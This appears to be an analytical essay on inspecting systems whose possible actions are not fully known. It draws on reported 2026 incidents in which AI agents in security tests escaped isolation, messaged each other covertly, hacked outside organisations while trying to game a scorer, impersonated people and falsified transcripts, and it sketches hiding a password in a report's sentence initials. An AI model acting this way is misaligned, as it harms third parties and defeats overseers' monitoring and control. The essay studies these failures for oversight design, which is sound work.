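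In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards of its public products. It also did not run the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

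According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the isolation, exchanged information through an internal service meant for something else, and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

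In July, OpenAI (2026) believed that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the hidden strings by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into another company while trying to get past this check. Their model of the inspection was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the strings were obtained.

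In the basic inspection game, an inspectee that expects to be caught complies. Here the expectation of a check led to more violations, and the tasks may explain why. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some were impossible by mistake. On an impossible task, an agent scores nothing whether it fails honestly or is caught cheating. The penalty L is then zero, so no inspection rate below 100% deters cheating.

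OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were communicating. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' traffic brought down the internal service, and OpenAI's security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security fault, and the agents were in contact again by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

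Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to an investigation that linked the attack to OpenAI's own models the next day, nearly ten weeks after the first message. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the last step from a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and so discovered that it was responsible.

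OpenAI now requires the reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing about the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect something new.

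The outside investigation was also limited. The three researchers spent six days on site and left much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI also set the period the researchers could examine, which Fortune (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July, so their report does not cover the activity in May or how OpenAI missed it.

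### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was surprised in a different way while testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

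AISI had given the agents the access they used, but had not foreseen what they would use it for. No agent broke out of its test environment, which is the failure such environments are meant to prevent. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

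Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, about one in five. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in other runs where this did not happen.

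AISI could not tell how far the agents believed they were dealing with real people. Anthropic later reviewed the case and, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), found Mythos 5 very hard to divert from the attack even after telling the model that the developers were real. This makes it harder to explain the behaviour as a mistaken belief that the developers were fictional.

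The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the 28th and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI has since tightened internet access and begun adding live monitoring and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### What brought the violations to light

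| Case | What the inspection covered | What happened outside it | How it came to light | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Declared material and sites | Enrichment at undeclared sites | Inspections with wider powers after a war | Years, with parts hidden until 1995 |
| Volkswagen | Emissions on a known laboratory cycle | Higher emissions on the road | An outside road study | About six years to the study, seven to the admission |
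| OpenAI | Performance of isolated agents | Contact between agents and attacks on other systems | The victim's defences and a security alert | Nearly ten weeks |
| AISI | Performance on a simulated network | Actions against real people | General security monitoring | Three days |

Each discovery came from a source that did not share the inspection's blind spot. A road test does not depend on the laboratory cycle, and a network alarm responds to traffic regardless of the agent's task. Chance also helped, most of all in Iraq, where inspectors gained wider access only because the country lost a war. In the AI cases, the alarms were already in place for other purposes.

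Victims can also reveal a violation, but only if they notice it, as Hugging Face's security team did. According to the Associated Press, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal of health statistics on 18 June, and the public learned of it on 24 September. The research lab Transluce found signs of failed attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June, and reported them in late September.

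Searches of old records have found more cases. Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed over 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins at outside organisations. Google confirmed in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired, that a Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

New cases have appeared since the testers changed their rules. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October in which agents that another company was testing probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October for what they call control incidents. These are significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on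 their task or on human oversight without anyone directing them to. Like the IAEA's reforms, this definition covers a category of violation rather than a specific method.

### The cases that nobody found

These cases are known only because somebody discovered the violations. They show that violations outside the inspector's model happen, but not how common they are, because undiscovered violations are missing. They probably also overstate how often and how quickly violations are discovered, because a violation that leaves visible damage or crosses a monitored network is more likely to be recorded than a careful one.

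The same problem affects the best available figures on delay. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. That median covers only disclosed incidents, so it would still be 70 days if half of all such incidents never came to light. The list is also biased towards quick disclosures because it ran only to 30 October 2026. An incident that began in September could appear on it only if it was disclosed within about two months.

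METR faced this difficulty in its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, reasoning that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour and would probably catch worse tendencies too. By the day METR published the assessment, agents from unreleased OpenAI models had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for more than six weeks, and the people who would lead the security response in July did not yet understand what was happening. METR also warned that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

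## Guarantees that hold when some actions are unknown

The road test that exposed Volkswagen measured what came out of the exhaust, so it worked without the testers knowing how the company cheated. Some formal guarantees similarly hold even when the inspectee has actions the inspector has never thought of, as long as the inspector can measure something reliably.

### Paying for results

Economists study a related problem in which a principal hires an agent and sees only the output, not the agent's actions, so she ties the agent's pay to the output. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks what contract she should offer if she knows only some of the agent's possible actions. He has her judge each contract by its worst case, meaning her lowest expected payoff over every set of actions that includes the ones she knows. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) points out that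 no contract guarantees her anything unless she knows at least one worthwhile action.

Suppose the principal knows of one action, with an expected output of 100 and a cost to the agent of 25, and she offers the agent half of whatever it produces. The known action gives the agent an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25, so the agent will choose a different action only if it expects at least 25 from that one too. Its payoff is its pay minus the cost of the action, and the cost cannot be negative, so its expected pay is also at least 25. The principal keeps the other half of the output, which equals the agent's pay, so she can expect at least 25 whichever action the agent chooses.

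If the agent's share is α, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α times what she pays out. A known action with expected output Y and cost k gives the agent αY − k, so her guarantee is

((1 − α)/α) × (αY − k).

| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Principal's payoff if the agent takes it | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
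| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.8 |

A small share gives the agent little reason to produce anything, and a large one leaves little for the principal. Carroll shows that the best share is √(k/Y), which is 50% here and guarantees the principal (√Y − √k)², or 25.

The principal can't count on more than that. If the agent also has a free action with an expected output just above 50, it prefers that action, and the principal's payoff drops from 50 to about 25. If she knew the agent could only take the known action or do nothing, she could offer slightly more than a quarter of the output and keep nearly 75. Not knowing whether the agent has other actions therefore lowers her guaranteed payoff by about 50.

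The contract ensures only that the principal gets a fixed multiple of what the agent is paid, so an unknown action can benefit the agent and hurt the principal. For example, a free action with an output of 60 raises the agent's payoff from 25 to 30 and lowers the principal's from 50 to 30. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal.

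Other kinds of contract can do much worse than a fixed share. Suppose the principal pays 50 for any output of 60 or more. An agent with a free action that produces exactly 60 takes it and collects 50, leaving the principal 10. Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees more than the best fixed share. His proof still works if the agent has at most one action the principal doesn't know about, but not if the principal can assume that the unknown actions resemble the known ones.

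*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that the principal can do better by choosing the contract at random. In the example, she could toss a coin to choose between a 40% and a 60% share, and tell the agent the result before it acts. Her worst case rises from 25 to about 29, because the unknown action that hurts her most differs between the two shares. This assumes that the agent's set of actions does not depend on how the coin lands.

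*Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends the result to several measured outcomes. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a version in which the principal knows each action's cost and average reward, but not how the reward varies. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) makes a similar assumption about effort that produces a noisy signal. These last two versions are less useful to an inspector worried about unmodelled actions, because they assume the principal has a complete list of actions and is unsure only of their effects.

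### What the contract needs to measure

In the inspection game, no inspection rate deters a violation that inspections never find, but giving the inspectee a share of the output can. Suppose the inspectee's work is worth 3 per round to the inspector, and such a violation gains the inspectee 1 but destroys the work's value. If the inspectee receives a share α of that value, it loses 3α by violating, so any share above one third deters the violation. The inspector never has to find the violation, but it must notice the lost value before it pays.

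This fails if the inspectee gains 3 or more from the violation, because even giving it the whole output would not deter the violation. Carroll makes the same point about agents with private gains. In the example with an output of 100, if an unknown action could bring the agent a private gain of up to 11, the best share rises to 60% and the guarantee falls to 16. If the private gain could reach 75, no contract guarantees the principal anything. He says the model does not suit situations where the agent might steal all the output. An inspector that cannot put an upper limit on b therefore has no more of a guarantee here than with inspection rates.

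The output also has to include everything the principal cares about. A free action that produces 51 but does 40 worth of damage where she does not look still earns the agent more than the known action. She records a payoff of 25.5, but after the damage she has lost 14.5.

The guarantee also requires the agent to respond to pay, though the agent needn't reason perfectly. If the agent may settle for up to 5 less than the best payoff available, the principal's guarantee at a 50% share falls from 25 to 20. If the agent does not care about pay at all, the principal has no guarantee.

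A developer can make an AI system's training reward proportional to a measured output, but that output is usually a test score, which covers only part of what the developer values. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a good score, and the score did not count the damage. It is also unclear how closely a system's behaviour after training follows its training reward.

### Counting what cannot vanish

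Nuclear inspectors can detect theft without knowing how the thief did it. They compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount that is there. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes this method, called material accountancy, as a cornerstone of safeguards.

The calculation covers the time between two complete measurements of a plant's stock. If PB is the stock at the start, X what came in, Y what went out and PE the stock at the end, the "material unaccounted for" is

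MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg should have 105 kg. If inspectors find 102 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Plutonium disappears only through slow, predictable radioactive decay, so the MUF is 3 kg whether someone carried the plutonium out, piped it through a wall or used a method no inspector has imagined.

How well this works depends on how precisely inspectors can measure. They can count sealed objects such as fuel rods, so the IAEA investigates any nonzero material unaccounted for (MUF) at plants that handle them. Some MUF is normal at plants that dissolve fuel or work with powder, because measurements there have errors. The agency expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel and 25% for stored waste. It counts 8 kg of plutonium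 as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

Lyman (2005), a critic of the system at the Union of Concerned Scientists, applies these figures to a large Japanese plant at Rokkasho, which was then being tested, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plutonium the plant would handle in a year, while the measurement error was about 1%. The physicist Marvin Miller had estimated in 1990 that inspectors who fully measured the stock once a year could reliably detect only a loss of 246 kg or more, which is over 30 significant quantities.

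Miller's 246 kg implies a typical error of about 75 kg. If inspectors set their alarm to go off one year in twenty when nothing is stolen, a theft of 8 kg triggers it about 6% of the time, far below the 20% that deterrence requires in the running example. So material accountancy covers every method of theft but, at this plant and with these measurement methods, hardly detects a theft of 8 kg. More frequent measurements and better instruments help, but an operator could respond by stealing a little at a time.

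Lyman also describes how slowly people acted on discrepancies. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Much of it had probably stuck to the equipment, but the instruments that measured these deposits were accurate only to about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg.

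The method did detect an unforeseen loss at Thorp, a reprocessing plant in Britain. A broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and several of the plant's safety indicators were not working. The staff who kept the material accounts were the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, when their numbers did not match. They weren't looking for a leak. By then the pipe had been leaking for eight months.

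An operator that wants to hide a theft can still tamper with the measurements. The IAEA lists ways to do this, including falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, and replacing stolen material with dummies. An inspector must foresee these methods or make its measurements hard to tamper with, so it does need some list of actions, though a shorter one that only has to include ways to corrupt a measurement.

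Material accountancy also applies only to declared material, so it could not have revealed Iraq's secret enrichment. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even with its wider powers, the agency could not be sure of finding every undeclared activity.

### Accounting for computing power

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would apply the same idea to the chips that train and run AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework partly on the IAEA's. An inspector would measure the total use of the chips in a data centre and check how much of it the declared work explains. If the unexplained part is too small for a large training run, the operator cannot have secretly done one there.

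Computing power is a sensible thing to count because large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips, which take up space and draw a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues point out that data and algorithms leave a much smaller physical trace. But computing power is not conserved as plutonium is. A chip that stands idle for an hour loses that hour's capacity, and a busy chip's useful output can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak, depending on the task, the hardware and the software.

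Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. It declares work that would fill all that time if the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. The inspector can confirm how much work was done but not how fast the chips ran.

| Speed the chips really reached | Chip-hours the declared work took | Chip-hours left for something else |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of peak | 720,000 | 0 |
| 40% of peak | 540,000 | 180,000 |
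| 60% of peak | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| 90% of peak | 240,000 | 480,000 |

To be safe, the inspector could assume high efficiency, say 60%. Then an honest operator that reached 30% could explain only half of its chips' time and would look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best speed that similar projects reach in practice and helping honest operators reach it. That narrows the gap, but uncertainty about efficiency is still likely to be much larger than the 1% error at a plutonium plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and an operator could disguise extra work as this repetition.

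*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests calculating each cloud customer's computing use from the provider's logs and billing records. Auditors would then depend on the provider's own records, whereas nuclear inspectors also take their own measurements. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose using an electricity meter outside the operator's control to detect the regular rhythm of a large training run. In their simulations, the meter caught most runs even when the operator tried to hide them, but other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. They tested it against eight ways of hiding a run, and an operator might find others.

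The closest match to nuclear accountancy is a register of chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws that comparison. Inspectors can count chips, as they can sealed fuel rods, and so detect a missing one however it was removed. The register records where chips are but not what they do, and it omits chips that were never registered. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres. To find those, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking the chip supply chain and inspecting suspicious sites, which tend to use a lot of power and give off heat.

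In all these proposals, the inspectee is a state or a company that develops or runs AI. If the inspectee is the AI system itself, the accounts may reveal that it is running many unauthorised copies of itself on monitored chips. They would not reveal that it had hidden a security hole in a program it was asked to write, because the declared task explains all the computing it used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that its chip-monitoring methods probably won't withstand a superintelligent system that tries to subvert them.

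### Learning from losses

An inspector can also adjust its policy according to the losses from its past choices. Online learning methods choose from a fixed set of options each round and shift towards those that have had lower losses. Their guarantees concern regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight.

A standard method gives every option the same weight at first. Each round, it picks an option at random in proportion to the weights, then shrinks each option's weight according to how much that option would have lost. With N options, T rounds and losses between 0 and M, its expected regret is at most

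M × √(T × ln N / 2).

The bound holds whatever the opponent does, even if it changes its behaviour every round. It requires only a list of the learner's own options and an upper limit on the loss per round, not a list of the opponent's actions.

Suppose the inspector can choose an inspection rate of 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%, and its loss in the running example is never above 10.

| Rounds | Largest possible regret in total | Per round |
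|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 284 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 897 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,970 | 0.01 |

The inspector's total shortfall keeps growing but the average per round shrinks, so in the long run the inspector does about as well as if it had known the best rate from the start. Against an inspectee with b = 3, which violates at the 25% rate and complies at the others, a learner set up for 1,000 rounds announces the 25% rate about three times and then almost never again. Those rounds cause a total harm of about 20.

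Balcan and colleagues applied this approach to security games in *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015). Later papers on games where one side commits first include *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022), *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) and *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024).

The method requires the inspector to learn what it lost. In the version above, the inspector must also know what it would have lost at the other rates, which depends on how the inspectee would have responded to them. The inspector can work this out if it has a list of the inspectee's possible payoffs. Otherwise it must keep trying different rates, which slows learning.

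If the inspectee violates in every round and the inspector never finds out about the harm, the inspector's only recorded loss is the cost of inspecting. The learning method then makes things worse by steering the inspector towards the lowest inspection rate on the menu.

An inspector can have small regret and still lose a lot, even if it learns of every violation. If the inspectee uses an undetectable violation every round, the inspector loses 10.25 per round at an inspection rate of 25% and more at any higher rate. After enough rounds, its average loss is close to 10.25, but its regret per round is close to zero because no rate on the menu would have given a smaller loss. Regret bounds only compare the inspector's loss with what its alternatives would have given, so they do not show whether any of those alternatives was acceptable.

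The bound also allows early losses, on the assumption that many later rounds will make up for them. That assumption fails if a violation does permanent damage. If a single violation can do harm of 1 million, M is 1 million and the bound for 1,000 rounds is about 28 million. An inspectee could comply for 999 rounds while the inspector moved towards the 25% rate, and then violate in the last round with a 75% chance of escaping detection. The expected harm is 750,000, well within the bound. An inspectee whose violation disables the inspector can violate even sooner, because the inspector has no later rounds in which to apply what it learned.

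Regret bounds therefore suit small, frequent, visible violations such as fare dodging. For a violation that must not happen even once, the inspector needs a limit on the loss in each round. Its maximin strategy gives such a limit when the list of the inspectee's actions is complete.

### Removing actions

The inspector can try to make its list complete by taking away every action that is not on it. Suppose an AI system handles a company's invoices and can act only by sending requests to a small gateway program. The gateway pays only approved suppliers, at most 100 per invoice and five invoices a day. Whatever its goals and reasoning ability, the system cannot misdirect more than 500 a day through payments. The gateway limits H in the loss bound (1 − qd)H, so the inspector has a bound even if it never inspects. The gateway can also hold each payment until after the random draw for an inspection.

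The gateway itself must work correctly. Testers can try only a sample of requests, and they may not think to try a payment of −1,000, which is under the limit of 100 but might take money from the supplier's account. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification for every possible input. If the specification says that payments must lie between 0 and 100, a gateway that accepts −1,000 cannot be proved correct, even if nobody thought of that case. A computer can check a proof step by step, so a weak inspector can rely on a proof found by a far more capable system.

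Baker and colleagues mention formal verification as one way to audit an AI developer's code. They warn that it may severely constrain how developers write the code and slow them down, and that verifying software is still a hard research problem. They also suggest a less burdensome restriction that requires developers to write training code in a fixed structure, in which a model's parameters can change only through the usual small training steps. A developer then could not simply overwrite the parameters with ones prepared elsewhere, and the inspector could concentrate on the few parts of the code that the developer can still choose.

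Inspectors can also restrict hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting the data links between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips in different groups could then not exchange data fast enough to train one large model together, so the inspector would not need to account for what each chip did. The inspector could probably enforce the limits with existing network equipment, physical inspections and cameras. The limits might also block permitted uses that need fast links, such as generating video. They would stop working if someone found a way to train large models over slow connections, and researchers are making progress on that.

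A proof covers a description of the gateway, but the real gateway is a physical machine. In 2014, researchers showed that rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits stored in neighbouring rows. In the usual model of a program, reading memory changes nothing, so a program can be correct in every line and still fail on real hardware if something else on the same machine can use this technique. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation, few enough for an inspector to ignore. But an inspectee that causes errors on purpose can choose how many occur and where.

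Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by examining the machine. Baker and colleagues discuss scanning the layers of a chip to check its design, using packaging that reveals tampering, and looking for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Each check is designed to find a problem that someone has already thought of.

The specification can also be incomplete. A gateway that follows its rules perfectly would still pay an approved supplier that had made a private deal with the AI system. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an internal service, so proving that their permitted tools worked as intended would not have stopped them from communicating unless the proof also covered that service.

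Despite these gaps, a restricted interface is still the most useful of these methods for an inspector that faces a much more capable inspectee. It limits the harm in every round, including the first, whatever the inspectee wants. But the restrictions also rule out useful work, and this loss grows with the number of ways the inspector wants the inspectee to help.

### When nothing the inspector measures changes

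Suppose an AI system at a company reads a secret password and passes it to an outsider through the first letters of the sentences in an ordinary report. The report is as good as usual, so payment under a contract based on output is unchanged. The company records no loss, because copying the password leaves the original in place and uses too little computing to show up in any account, so an inspector who learns from recorded losses has nothing to learn from. The gateway lets the report through because writing reports is permitted.

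Four methods replace the list of the inspectee's possible actions with an assumption about what the inspector can observe. Paying for output assumes that harm lowers the output, keeping accounts assumes that whatever is stolen goes missing, learning from losses assumes that losses come to light, and restricting the interface assumes that everything the system does passes through the gateway in a form the inspector can judge.

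An inspector who doesn't know every way a system could smuggle out data can sometimes still limit how much text it sends. At one megabyte a day, smuggling out a one-gigabyte file would take at least 1,000 days. This limit makes it hard to steal a large AI model but doesn't protect a 20-character password.

Assumptions about measurements have an advantage over a list of the inspectee's actions, because an inspector can test the assumptions but has no similar way to test whether the list is complete. For example, the inspector can remove a known amount of plutonium and see whether the accounts show the loss, or plant a harmless fake password and see whether anyone outside tries to use it.
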